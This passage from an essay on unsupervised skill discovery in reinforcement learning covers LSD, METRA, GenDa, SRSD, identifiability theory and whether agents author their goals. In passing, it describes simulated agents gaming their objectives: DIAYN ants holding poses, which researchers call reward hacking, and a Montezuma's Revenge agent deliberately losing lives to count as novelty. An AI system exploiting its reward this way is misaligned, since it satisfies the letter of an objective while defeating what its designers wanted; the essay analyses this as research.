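Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz constraint. Now a leg movement of 0.1 units can earn a reward of at most 0.1, while walking 10 units can earn up to 10. Removing any one component of this reward, including the constraint, drastically reduced the area the ant covered.

Because z now stands for a direction, the agent can use the skills to reach places it never visited in training. To get from s to a goal g, it computes φ(g) − φ(s) and sets z to point that way. One experiment tested this with a point that moves on a plane. Each training attempt lasted 10 steps, and afterwards the point had 100 steps to reach a goal. With goals up to 10 units away along each axis, LSD and a version of DIAYN restricted to position always succeeded. With goals up to 80 units away, LSD reached 92 per cent of them, the restricted DIAYN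 15 per cent and plain DIAYN 5 per cent.

Measuring the distance between states means combining different units, however, and there is no natural way to equate a metre of travel with a degree of rotation at a joint. The experimenters rescaled each number in the observation by how much it varied over 10,000 attempts with random actions. They acknowledge that the skills still depend on the shape of the reachable region in this rescaled space. Walking scores higher because a robot can keep moving away from its starting point, whereas a joint soon reaches the end of its range. For the ant, the learned φ was almost unrelated to the leg joints, which swing back and forth as it walks.

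The form of z also affected which skills LSD learned. When z gave a direction, LSD mostly found ways of travelling. When z was instead one of 16 separate labels, the ant learned five ways of travelling, six of rotating, three poses and two flips.

### METRA and distance in time

LSD's distances make little sense for camera images, so *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) measures the distance from one state to another as the smallest number of time steps the agent would need to get there. Like the similar distance in Guo and colleagues' entropy, this distance depends more on the robot and its surroundings than on the sensors.

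METRA's objective is

maximise E[Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))ᵀz], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 whenever s and s′ are one step apart.

Suppose z is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and one step takes the latent code from (2.0, 1.0) to (2.6, 1.8). The change is (0.6, 0.8), so the reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, the most the constraint allows for a single step. A move of the same length at right angles to z, such as (0.8, −0.6), gives a reward of 0, and one in the opposite direction to z gives −1.

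When these rewards are added up over an attempt, the intermediate codes cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last. An ant that swings a leg out and back earns nothing in total, since its code returns to where it started. If it moves into a pose ten steps away and holds it, it earns at most 10, however long the attempt lasts. If it walks for 200 steps to a place it could not have reached sooner, it can earn up to 200.

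METRA's designers therefore no longer have to tell the agent that position matters. When φ has only two coordinates, the objective is highest if they represent whatever the agent can change over the longest stretches of time, and for an ant in an open space that is its position. Under simplifying assumptions, Park and colleagues prove that a variant of the method is equivalent to principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which data vary most) with distance measured in time. They also write that when the latent space has limited room, the choice of distance determines "the *priority* by which the behaviors are learned."

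Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots and tasks. Only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around in varied ways from camera images. Methods that seek out every new state did badly even on the simulated ant with its ordinary sensors, because the possible combinations of position and joint angles are nearly endless. METRA's skills also produced the best or nearly the best results on all five later tasks.

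The comparison used no task rewards, recordings or restricted observations, but the experimenters did help by colouring the floor so that the robots could work out their position from the images, and by setting the number of dimensions of z separately for each robot. The reward also handles one-way changes poorly. If a robot can fall off a ledge in one step but needs 100 to climb back, the constraint keeps the codes for the top and bottom within one unit of each other, so even the climb earns little.

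### A defence of mutual information

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for "mutual information skill learning"), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute the apparent lesson of METRA's success, that mutual information was the wrong thing to maximise. They point out that METRA's code uses a single penalty for all pairs of neighbouring states instead of enforcing its constraint on each pair, so the squared length of a step in the latent space has to be at most 1 only on average. For example, half the steps could have a squared length of 1.5 and the other half 0.5. After 20 million steps of training on the ant, the average squared length was 0.9884, with individual values varying around it.

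With the constraint in this weaker form, METRA's way of learning φ closely resembles contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match things that belong together and to separate those that do not. Here it matches each step with the skill that produced it. Zheng and colleagues show that METRA's objective for φ approximates

E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz] − E[log E_z′[exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz′)]],

where z′ is a skill drawn at random. This expression is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and steps. The first term rewards steps that point along their own skill, and the second penalises steps that fit other skills just as well.

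The paper's own method, contrastive successor features, maximises this bound directly, with extra weight on the second term, so it doesn't need METRA's constraint. It also estimates future reward differently, using a network that predicts the total future change in φ, discounted over time, instead of a single number. If the prediction is (5, 2) and z is (0.6, 0.8), the expected reward is 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. On six simulated tasks, with ten runs of each, the simpler method did about as well as METRA. METRA was slightly better at getting the humanoid to a goal and keeping it there, and which method did better varied on other tasks.

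The result only partly supports mutual information as an objective. Both methods reward the policy with (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, which leaves out the second term of the bound. When Zheng and colleagues restored that term, so that the policy maximised the full mutual information objective, their agent failed to discover skills. Performance also collapsed when they used other formulas to compare steps with skills, although these also give valid bounds on mutual information. So one can describe the successful methods in terms of mutual information, but the objective alone doesn't explain why their skills are better than DIAYN's. The improvement depends on choices about the reward and the form of the network, which researchers made by testing alternatives.

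### The field in 2026

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) built on METRA in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*. They found that METRA wastes much of its stored experience because the meaning of z drifts. Each stored attempt is labelled with the z the agent was following at the time, but φ changes during training, so the same movement may later correspond to a different direction. Their method, GenDa, replaces the stored label with the direction the attempt took according to the current φ, which is similar to relabelling goals in hindsight. Relabelling could let all the directions bunch together, so GenDa adds a term that spreads them out.

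The second problem was that the effect of METRA's skills depended on where the robot started. The same skill could take the humanoid in one direction from the centre of the floor and in another from a different spot. GenDa's policy therefore receives a summary of the state that leaves out what φ already encodes, which is mostly position. The table gives the share of attempts in which the humanoid reached its goal, averaged over four runs, when a second policy chose among the trained skills.

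| Task | METRA | Contrastive successor features | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start, random goal | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Random start, random goal | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Easy maze | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hard maze | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

After 2 million steps of skill discovery instead of 10 million, GenDa still reached 0.73 and 0.77 on the first two tasks, though only 0.14 in the hard maze. METRA slightly outscored GenDa, 0.81 to 0.78, with a four-legged robot, a fixed start and a random goal. But GenDa's large lead with random starts suggests that covering a lot of ground in training was a poor guide to how reusable the skills were.

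Rewarding distance also has its own bias. Park, Oh and colleagues report that it encourages large movements and hinders the small, precise ones a robot needs to handle objects. A robot hand turning a screw, for example, barely changes position. They suggest letting the skill specify the size of a movement as well as its direction.

Other researchers have kept DIAYN's objective and changed the discriminator's input. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, trained 100 skills in simulation for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, and then ran them on the real robot. They compared one discriminator that received all 33 numbers describing the robot's motion with three that each received a part: the velocities, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the joints. With three discriminators, the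 agent can't earn the full reward through the joints alone.

The single discriminator's reward rose fastest, but most of its skills were stationary poses, and they covered only 22.2 per cent of the range of states. Skills learned with the three discriminators together covered 58.7 per cent, and those learned with the best alternative, a single discriminator that saw only velocities and gravity, covered 49.6 per cent. Cui and colleagues computed coverage from velocities and gravity but not from the joints, where poses differ most. The 22.2 per cent figure is therefore low partly because of which kinds of variety they chose to count.

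The designers also added six hand-written terms to the robot's reward that penalised vertical speed, tilting rotation, collisions, high torques and abrupt changes in the joints or the commands. These penalties make sense for a machine that can break, but they also make jumping less rewarding than walking.

### Bringing in human judgement

A distance objective makes robots travel, but it does not specify which kinds of travel people want. Some researchers therefore build human judgement into skill discovery. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) argue that without guidance agents often learn unsafe or irrelevant behaviour. In their example of an agent that should learn to play football, sleeping and painting are easy to tell apart, but neither helps it play.

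Hussonnois and colleagues describe several earlier ways to guide skill discovery, including demonstrations, videos, safety constraints and prompts for language models. In language-guided discovery, a person describes the context, and a language model helps to steer the agent towards suitable behaviour. Hussonnois and colleagues object that the user has to supply this knowledge before training, so it cannot adapt to what the agent does. In another approach, people say which of two behaviours they prefer. This gets less efficient as the number of kinds of behaviour grows, because any one comparison is less likely to concern a given kind.

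In SRSD, a person watches short segments of behaviour and either assigns each to a category, such as running or kicking the ball, or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and the agent earns extra reward for behaviour that the network places in a relevant category. The other parts of the reward still favour exploration and distinguishable skills. Part of the skill variable z names a category, and the designers divide the skills equally among the categories so that the agent does not settle on the easiest one.

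In the main experiments, a program rather than a person supplied up to 1,400 labels. SRSD generally did better than methods without human guidance on later tasks with four simulated robots. This is not very surprising, because the relevant categories were the test tasks themselves and the program used the rewards for those tasks to produce its labels. The agent rarely produced anything relevant by itself, which is more telling. When the program labelled randomly chosen segments, only about 15 per cent were relevant for one robot and 2 per cent for another. In a small trial, the experimenters labelled 400 segments of a simple navigation task themselves in about 20 minutes, with similar results.

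Recordings of human movement can also guide skill discovery. Meta Motivo, Meta's controller for a simulated humanoid, is a *behavioural foundation model*, a single policy trained in advance that can carry out many tasks without further training. Its latent space represents tasks as well as states and behaviours, so the program can turn a reward function, a target pose or a recorded movement into a code z for the policy to act on. During training, a discriminator compares the humanoid's behaviour with motion-capture recordings of people and rewards it for resembling them. Meta Motivo's developers added the discriminator because objectives without such data often have little to do with the tasks that people later want done. A humanoid can reach a pose in many ways that no human would choose, and training with the recordings makes those ways less likely.

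### Correcting a learner or choosing its goals at one remove

In most of this history, researchers looked at what an agent had learned, judged it poor and rewrote the objective. One could see this as ordinary correction, as when a teacher notices that a pupil has misunderstood an exercise, and some of the changes do fit that description. For example, out-of-date labels in METRA's training made the agent worse at moving along z, which is a fault by METRA's own objective, and GenDa's relabelling fixes it.

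The change from distinguishability to distance is harder to describe in this way. An ant that holds 50 recognisable poses has done what DIAYN's objective rewards. Cui and colleagues call such behaviour *reward hacking*, the usual term for earning reward in a way that the designers did not intend. The term is fair, but it depends on what the designers intended, which is not contained in the agent or its objective.

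Designers can reply that they never cared about the objective itself. They used distinguishability as a stand-in for usefulness in later tasks, and later researchers replaced it when it turned out to be a bad one. This seems right as an account of the research. It means that the designers were correcting their own mistake, but also that they chose the new objective because it led to the kind of skill they already wanted.

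The experiments also changed one thing at a time, as the test for source requires. With the same simulated ant, DIAYN found poses when its discriminator received the full state and movement when the discriminator received only velocities. LSD's ant covered far less ground without the constraint. Whether these robots posed or travelled therefore depended largely on the design, and only slightly on each robot's own experience.

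Such a choice can be very specific. Meier and Mujika also tried their method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a character explores rooms full of enemies. The agent first learned to lose all its lives. Random play loses lives quickly, and the screen shows how many remain, so the method counted a screen with zero lives as a new and successful discovery. But losing those lives made exploration harder, because the game then ended at the next mistake. After Meier and Mujika cut the life counter out of the image, the agent collected a key and visited several rooms.

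The designers still left much open. METRA's formula has no term for walking, and nobody specified the humanoid's gait or required φ to encode position. Someone who rewards distance in time can expect an ant to travel without knowing how it will move its legs. SRSD's designers decide more, because they name the categories, and motion recordings influence even the style of a movement. "Choosing its goals at one remove" is a fair description of all these methods if it means that designers choose the kind of goal and training determines the particular goals.

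An objective defined without reference to any task can also reflect the tasks its designers had in mind. Researchers tried many objectives on the same few simulated bodies and kept those whose skills moved the bodies far or helped with later tasks. METRA needs no human labels during training, but people had already watched simulated ants stand still under earlier objectives and judged this inadequate. The agents could not make that judgment themselves, because nothing in DIAYN, LSD or METRA lets an agent compare standing still with walking and reject the objective that led it to stand still.

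## How much of what is learned do the designer's choices settle?

When researchers rewrote DIAYN's objective, simulated ants learned to walk instead of holding poses. The objective is only one of the things designers fix before training.

| What the designer fixes | What this can change |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Which differences between situations the agent can register at all |
| Source of the data | Which situations the network learns to represent; Péré and colleagues' training images, for example, never showed the arm |
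| Number of latent dimensions | How many features fit into a code, and so which ones the network leaves out |
| Prior, the distribution that codes or skills should follow | Which codes count as valid goals, or how often each skill gets practice |
| Distance measure | Which outcomes count as close to a goal |
| Goal-picking rule | How much practice goes to common, rare or difficult goals |
| Objective | Whether skills only have to differ or also have to lead far away |
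| Episode resets | Where each attempt starts, and whether falling over ends it |

The table does not show how much each choice matters. Comparisons that change only the design or only the experience suggest that the design and the environment together determine most of what an agent can aim for. What happens during an individual agent's training seems to matter less, and some of the variation between agents is due to chance.

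Recent methods add to the designer's choices. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds symmetries into the representation of skills, and describes other recent work that uses prior knowledge to improve distance-based methods. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) trains its encoder on reference motions before the agent begins to discover skills.

### How a puck can drop out of the goal space

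In a hypothetical example, a robot arm pushes a small puck in view of a camera, and a VAE learns to compress the 84-by-84-pixel images. The arm covers 400 pixels and the puck 25, and both differ from the table by one unit of brightness. The VAE's designers define the reconstruction error as the sum of the squared errors of all pixels, which gives every pixel the same weight. Leaving the arm out of a reconstruction therefore adds 400 to the error, sixteen times as much as leaving out the puck.

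Whether the puck survives depends on the penalty for putting information into the code. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, so leaving out the puck costs 12.5 and leaving out the arm costs 200. Specifying which of about 400 places an object occupies takes log 400, or roughly 6, units of information, and training multiplies this by β. With β = 1, the penalty is 6 for each object, and it pays to encode both. With β = 5 the penalty is 30, and the network does better to encode the arm and ignore the puck. (RIG used β = 5 and did learn to push a puck, but the effect of a given β depends on how the designers scale the error.)

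The arm could now push the puck without changing the code. If the reward is the distance between codes, as in RIG, no goal would concern the puck and moving it would earn no reward. The designer could bring the puck back into the code with a small change to the set-up. If the camera were moved so that everything looked twice as wide and high, the puck would cover 100 pixels and the penalty for leaving it out would be 50, which is more than 30. Doubling the puck's contrast with the table would have the same effect.

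The goal space also depends on the arm's experience. If the arm never touches the puck, the puck is in the same place in every image, and the decoder can draw it there without using the code. The goal space includes the puck's position only if something moves the puck during training and the designer's settings make its position worth encoding.

### Many spaces fit the same images

Even if the code keeps both objects, the images do not determine how its coordinates divide them up. Let x stand for the arm's horizontal position and y for the puck's, and suppose that they vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Now replace them with

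u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2.

The coordinates u and v also vary independently and follow standard bell curves, but both change by 0.71 when the arm alone moves by one unit. A decoder can recover x and y from u and v before drawing anything, so it produces exactly the same images with the same probabilities. No number of images could therefore show that x and y are the right coordinates rather than u and v.

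Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem arises whenever there are two or more independent coordinates. Infinitely many transformations then mix every coordinate with every other and leave the distribution of codes unchanged. This holds for uniform and other distributions as well as bell curves. A learner can therefore find the "true" factors only with assumptions about both the model and the data. Statisticians had known a closely related result since 1999.

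How much this matters depends on how an agent uses its codes. The modular agent of Laversanne-Finot and colleagues chose which coordinates to change, so with u in place of x it would move two objects together instead of one. This particular change would not affect RIG, because it is a rotation (combined with a reflection) and preserves all straight-line distances.

Other transformations would affect RIG too. Suppose the current code and the goal lie in the same direction from the centre, at distances 1 and 2, so they are 1 apart. Now twist the space so that codes at distance 2 move half a turn around the centre and codes at distance 1 stay put. The bell curve is the same in every direction, so the distribution of codes doesn't change, but the current code and the goal are now 3 apart. A real VAE is unlikely to learn such a sharp twist because its noisy codes favour smooth decoders, but that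 tendency is itself part of the design.

Locatello and colleagues also measured how much the objective matters in practice. They trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images, using six variants of the VAE, six strengths of regularisation (the extra penalty meant to separate the factors) and 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights). They then scored how cleanly each network had separated known factors that were withheld from it during training. On average, the choice of objective explained 37 per cent of the variation in the scores. Objective and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the seed.

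These percentages leave out the influence of the architecture and the data, because all the networks had the same architecture and ten latent coordinates, and the analysis treated each set of images separately. The scores also measure how neatly a network separates the factors, not whether its codes contain them. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that chance settles 41 per cent of a goal space. Neatness also has no agreed definition, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that the measures can give different results for which representations count as disentangled.

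The experiment also shows how human judgement can enter after training. Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to recognise the good networks without knowing the true factors, and found none. Choosing settings by their score helped when the measure and images stayed the same. With a new seed, the chosen settings then did at least as well as a random choice in 81 per cent of trials. With a different measure and different images, the figure was 55 per cent, barely above chance. Anyone who wants a neatly separated goal space therefore has to check candidates against factors they already know.

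Locatello and colleagues doubt that disentanglement explains the success of earlier applications, including RIG and the work of Laversanne-Finot and colleagues. The doubt seems fair for RIG, because its reward doesn't use the coordinates separately. The modular agent's better exploration in the disentangled space is some evidence that disentanglement does help, although the higher β used to produce that space also changes how much information the codes retain.

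### What acting adds to watching

The theorem concerns a learner that only receives images. An agent that acts has additional information, because it knows which skill it was using when the world changed. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, used this to prove what they describe as the first identifiability result for representation learning in reinforcement learning. It applies to contrastive successor features, the simplified relative of METRA that Zheng and colleagues proposed. Under certain conditions, the learned features φ satisfy

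φ(o) = A s,

where o is the observation, s is the true state of the world and A is a matrix that is the same for all states. One can then recover every number in the true state by taking weighted sums of the features.

The skills matter because they label the data. Training rewards the network for inferring the skill from two consecutive observations, so the features have to preserve the changes by which skills differ. If the skills change the world in enough different directions, the features must capture every part of the state. This rules out the twist described above, which is not linear, but still allows x and y to be mixed into u and v, so a feature could still blend the arm and the puck.

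The conditions are demanding. Every step must change the true state by the same total amount. Over all skills, these changes must be equally common in every direction, and under any one skill they must cluster around that skill's direction in a bell-like pattern. An ideal observer must be able to identify the skill from any single step, two different states must never look the same, and training must find the best possible solution. A real ant can hardly make changes equally common in every direction, since it can keep walking indefinitely but can raise its body only a little.

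Reizinger and colleagues defend the conditions on the distribution of changes by citing measurements from Zheng and colleagues. Those measurements are of changes in the learned features, whereas the theorem's conditions are about changes in the true states. The measurements would support the conditions if the features were already a suitable linear copy of the states, but that is close to what the theorem is supposed to prove.

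Their experiments are therefore more convincing than the defence of the assumptions. They trained agents in simulators, where the true state is known, and measured how well a linear formula could recover that state from the features. The formula recovered it well for a half-cheetah, an ant and a four-legged robot. In these three tests the network received the true state as its input, so it only had to avoid discarding information. In a fourth test, which used camera images of the four-legged robot, the features still matched the state well, but changes in the features matched changes in the state only moderately.

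The designers' choices still affected the result. When an ant practised only a small, fixed set of skills, it explored less and its features matched the state less well. The experimenters also set the number of features equal to the number of variables in the true state, which they knew from the simulator. With fewer features, a linear formula could no longer recover the whole state, though the agent still did well on later tasks. The number of features can determine whether the agent learns to represent just its position on the floor or its whole body, as METRA's two coordinates for the ant illustrate.

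### If the surroundings fix the content

If the theorem's conditions hold exactly, two agents with different networks and histories will learn features that contain the same information. Neither the agents nor their designers will have decided what that information is. Similarly, if two surveyors map an island independently, their maps agree because they have mapped the same coastline.

Showing that either the agent or the designer did not determine the content of a goal space does not show that the other did. Some of the content may already have been there to find, as it is for the surveyors.

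The surroundings may have a designer too, though. In a simulator, somebody wrote the list of numbers that make up the ant's true state. A physical robot has no such list, and what counts as the state depends on the level of description. One could describe a door by its angle or by the positions of all its screws.

A more important limit is that features are not goals. Three agents could all learn the true state perfectly and still pursue different goals. The first might follow METRA's reward and travel as far as it can in a chosen direction. The second might follow Skew-Fit's rule and seek the states it has visited least. The third might draw goals at random from the states it has seen most often. All three could distinguish the same situations, but they would spend their time in very different ones. Identifiability explains where the agent's distinctions come from, but the objective and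 the goal-picking rule still determine what the agent does with them. The theorem also does not settle which states count as close together, because the matrix A may stretch some directions more than others. Skew-Fit faces the same coordinate problem.

### Which behaviours maximise mutual information

For skills, the same question with the surroundings held fixed is which of the agent's possible behaviours the objective favours. Eysenbach and colleagues answer it for mutual information in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, which also showed why such an objective drops some skills. They describe each behaviour by the share of time the agent spends in each state. If the states are the three rooms of a building, three numbers that add up to 1 describe a behaviour.

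An agent that can perform two behaviours can also perform any mixture of them, by choosing between them at random at the start. The possible behaviours therefore fill a shape with flat sides and corners. If a task gives a fixed reward for each moment spent in each room, at least one corner earns the most reward possible. Every corner is also the best behaviour for some task of this kind, so an ideal set of skills would include all the corners.

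Mutual information is the average divergence between each skill's distribution over states and the average distribution of all skills:

I(S;Z) = E[D(ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s))].

The skills that survive are those farthest from the average. They are always corners of the set of possible behaviours, so each is the best behaviour for some task. But the agent may leave out other corners. Suppose a building has a left room, a right room and a cramped back room where it is hard for the robot to stay, and the set of possible behaviours has three corners.

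| Skill | Time in left room | Time in right room | Time in back room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

If the agent uses A and B equally often, the mutual information is 0.45 bits. Skill C diverges from their average by only 0.22 bits, so the agent maximises mutual information by never using C. Using all three equally would lower the mutual information to 0.34 bits. Yet on a later task in the back room, C would earn three times as much reward as A or B. C is a complete skill and not a mixture of A and B, but the agent drops it because it is harder to recognise.

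There also cannot be more distinct skills than states, unless the corners lie at exactly matching distances. There can be fewer, and Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with three states and only two skills. The maximum number of corners is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With four actions and ten states, there can be over a million corners but at most ten distinct skills, and giving the agent more labels would only produce duplicates. For a robot with continuous joint angles, the number of states has no practical limit, so the cap matters less, but the preference for recognisable extremes remains.

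The skills that the agent does learn are still useful as preparation for new tasks. Of all state distributions, the average of the skills' distributions has the smallest divergence to the behaviour farthest from it. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this average is the best starting point for an unknown task in the worst case. The proof assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution over states directly and is penalised for how far it moves, which they call "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". A real agent has to adjust the weights of a network. The analysis also lets the agent choose the probability of each skill and gives every skill its own policy, whereas DIAYN fixes equal probabilities and trains one network for all skills.

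*Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead measures divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Its objective can discover more of the corners, and one variant can in theory discover all of them. Only the designer's measure changes, while the building and what the robot can do in it stay the same, so any difference in the skills comes from the design. Neither analysis depends on the agent's history, because both describe the best solution and not how an agent might reach it.

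### The same objective with different experience

The route matters a lot in practice, because an agent first has to find out what it can do. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, ran simplified versions of existing methods in a maze with narrow passages. Most of the skills stayed in the agent's starting room, and they covered roughly the same places that an untrained policy reached by chance.

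Campos and colleagues attribute this to the same weakness that discouraged exploration in VIC. The agent can earn the full reward in familiar states but earns 0 in states it has never visited, so its first random movements have a lasting effect on the skills.

Their own method, EDL, also maximises mutual information but takes the states from a fixed collection that the skills should cover. A VAE assigns a code to each region of this collection, and the policy then learns to visit the states that the decoder associates with its code. In the maze, the resulting skills reached far more of the space. Because the objective was the same, the difference here came from the source of the states.

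How far this favours experience depends on who supplies the experience. The states in EDL can come from a separate exploration policy, existing recordings, or a program built with information about which states are possible. A user can also restrict them to the kinds of behaviour that seem desirable. Campos and colleagues blame the earlier failures on the way the agent's own behaviour influences the states it learns from, and they fix the states to remove that influence. The agent's early history strongly shaped its skills in this case, and the designers treated this as a fault to correct.

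Changing the random seed is a smaller intervention because it alters the agent's initial weights and random actions but not the design or the surroundings. Eysenbach and colleagues report that it did not noticeably affect DIAYN's skills. Their most direct evidence comes from five seeds on two simple problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car up a hill. They tracked how widely the skills' task rewards varied during training, and the pattern was similar for every seed. This is good evidence that the sets of skills were about equally diverse, but weaker evidence that they contained the same skills, because different behaviours can earn the same reward.

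Another experiment in the same paper relied on the seed making a difference. Eysenbach and colleagues took the demonstrations for the 600 imitation tasks from agents trained with a different seed, to ensure that none of the imitator's own skills had produced them. The two findings are compatible if the seed changes particular movements but not the general kinds of movement, just as two skills can divide a square grid in either direction and score the same.

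I think an agent could still be the author of its skills even if every run produces the same ones, just as two students who separately solve the same equation have each worked out the answer. Stable results do count against the idea that the skills express something peculiar to one agent, but unstable results would not have been much evidence of authorship either, since they would mainly have shown the influence of a random number. A better test would give identical agents different things to do early in training and check whether the differences last. EDL's comparison with earlier methods suggests that they can last when an agent explores poorly, whereas Skew-Fit's theorem implies that they eventually fade when it explores well.

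### Goals beyond the sensors and beyond the past

Colas and colleagues point out two limits that learned goal spaces share. One is that people define the larger space in which learning takes place. RIG and Skew-Fit learn goals that a camera can show, and skill discovery uses variables from the agent's state, often only a few. Training can select and rearrange the information in these inputs, but it cannot add a new kind of input.

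The agent's past experience also limits its goals. According to the survey, an agent with a learned space can set only goals within the convex hull of those it has already met, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If it has met the codes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can aim for (0.3, 0.3) but not for (1, 1). This limit is slightly too strict for a VAE, because a bell curve has no edge and occasionally yields a code outside the region, but such codes are rare and most lie close to familiar ones.

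Colas and colleagues propose language as a way for an agent to set itself goals unlike anything it has done. Their example, an agent called IMAGINE, learns goals as sentences with the help of a social partner, detects the templates behind those sentences, and recombines them into new ones. Three verbs, four colours and five objects give 60 possible sentences, and as few as five of them can contain every word. Colas and colleagues report that setting itself new goals in this way improved both the agent's exploration and its ability to generalise. Other systems combine known goals with "and", "or" and "not".

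Language lets an agent set some goals beyond its past experience, but its sensors still limit which goals it can pursue. To pursue a goal described in a sentence, the agent needs a reward function that can detect from its observations whether the sentence has come true. An agent without a microphone could put together "make the red ball squeak" from familiar words, but it would never learn whether it had succeeded. IMAGINE also depends on a social partner for its words, so even its most original goals use distinctions that somebody else has drawn.

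## Are latent codes and skills goals, and is their content the agent's own?

RIG and DIAYN both give the policy an extra input. In RIG it is a latent code, which the decoder can turn into an image showing where the arm should put the puck. In DIAYN it is a label such as the number 3, which doesn't resemble the behavior it stands for, such as a backflip. We need to know whether such a number is a goal at all, and how it comes to stand for anything, before we can ask who is the author of an agent's goals.

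### When a number is a goal

Colas and colleagues take their idea of a goal from the psychologists Elliot and Fryer, who define it as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. In reinforcement learning, the agent is committed in the sense that its policy acts on the code and a reward function scores the result.

A RIG code fits this definition fairly well. The code (0.3, 0.8) describes where the puck is when the encoder produces it from a camera image, and where the puck should be when the program uses it as a goal. The distance between the current code and the goal code gives a clear standard of success, which the arm can fail to meet.

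The best argument that DIAYN's labels are goals is that the discriminator supplies a standard for each one. Colas and colleagues describe the discriminator as a reward function specific to each skill. Under label 3, a state scores well if the discriminator assigns it to label 3, so the label serves as a code and the discriminator as a function that measures progress. A label can be part of a goal even though it is only an index, because the simplest kind of goal in their survey is also an entry in a list. In one system the survey cites, the entry tells the agent which object to reach, such as a guitar or a key. The survey notes that most papers on skill discovery do not mention goals, but a system can have goals even if its designers do not call them that.

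Pong and colleagues object that skills of this kind are diverse but "have no grounded interpretation". Their concern is with how a person would use the agent. A user can show a Skew-Fit agent a picture of a half-open door, but might have to try all 50 of a DIAYN agent's labels to find out whether any of them opens the door. This is a real drawback for the user, but a label that people can't interpret can still specify a goal for the agent.

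A more serious problem is that the label may not represent an end to the agent either. DIAYN's policy never uses the discriminator when it acts, so the robot would still do its backflip if the discriminator were deleted after training. DADS is a better candidate, because it learns to predict where each skill leads and uses those predictions to choose among skills. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems which search ahead with a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. An agent that chooses a skill because its model predicts a useful result seems to fit that description.

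The standard of success can also change during training. At first, a discriminator with 50 labels gives each a probability of about 2 per cent everywhere, so no state counts as a success for label 3. Suppose label 3 later comes to mean the left-hand room of three, and no skill uses the middle room. If somebody then locks the left room, the robot may end up in the middle one whenever it receives a 3. As training continues, the discriminator learns to associate the middle room with label 3, and the reward recovers because the target has moved to where the robot went. A person who set out for the left room and ended up in the middle one would have failed.

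A label therefore becomes a goal gradually. Before training, it has no standard of behaviour attached to it. Once the discriminator has settled, the label has a definite standard that training has shaped the robot's behaviour to meet, which is enough to make it a goal in a thin sense.

### Labels that start out interchangeable

This gradual change supports perhaps the strongest argument that the content of a skill belongs to the agent. Suppose we swap labels 3 and 7 in both the policy and the discriminator of a trained DIAYN agent. The robot now does under label 3 what it used to do under label 7, the discriminator classifies that behaviour as 3, and every reward is the same as before. Because the program draws all labels equally often, the mutual information is also unchanged. The objective gives the same score to all 50! (about 3 × 10⁶⁴) ways of matching 50 behaviours to 50 labels. Nothing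 else in the design favours one matching, so no designer decided what label 3 would mean.

Small accidents start the process that decides what each label means. With two labels and two rooms, the discriminator's random initial weights might give label A a probability of 0.51 in the left room and 0.49 in the right. Under label A, the reward is then log(0.51/0.5), about 0.02, on the left and −0.02 on the right. The policy starts to go left slightly more often under A, which makes the left room better evidence for A and raises the reward for going there. A comes to mean the left room because the agent kept going left under A.

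METRA's continuous skills have a similar freedom. Rotating all the skill directions and latent codes by the same angle leaves every dot product between them unchanged, and so every reward. Designers can remove this freedom. In SRSD, part of the skill variable stands for a category such as running, so that part has a meaning before training begins.

The argument refutes the claim that designers assign each skill its meaning, but it supports the agent's authorship less than it may seem to. If 50 children choose among 50 numbered coat pegs, no teacher decides who gets peg 3, but the children's choices don't affect who is in the class. Likewise, training might settle only which label goes with which behaviour, while the design and the environment settle the set of behaviours. Training contributes more where the set itself is open, as when two skills can divide a square grid into either top and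 bottom or left and right. Even then, a skill's meaning could be an accident that neither the designer nor the agent chose. To count it as the agent's own, we need an account of how learning could make it so.

### Dretske on meaning and learning

A calculator that adds 3 and 4 displays a 7, but its circuits respond only to voltages. The voltages stand for numbers because people built the calculator to be read that way. As Beckermann summarises it in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, Dretske (1985) generalised from such facts in *Machines and the mental*, arguing that people can respond to what symbols mean, while machines and animals can respond only to the symbols themselves.

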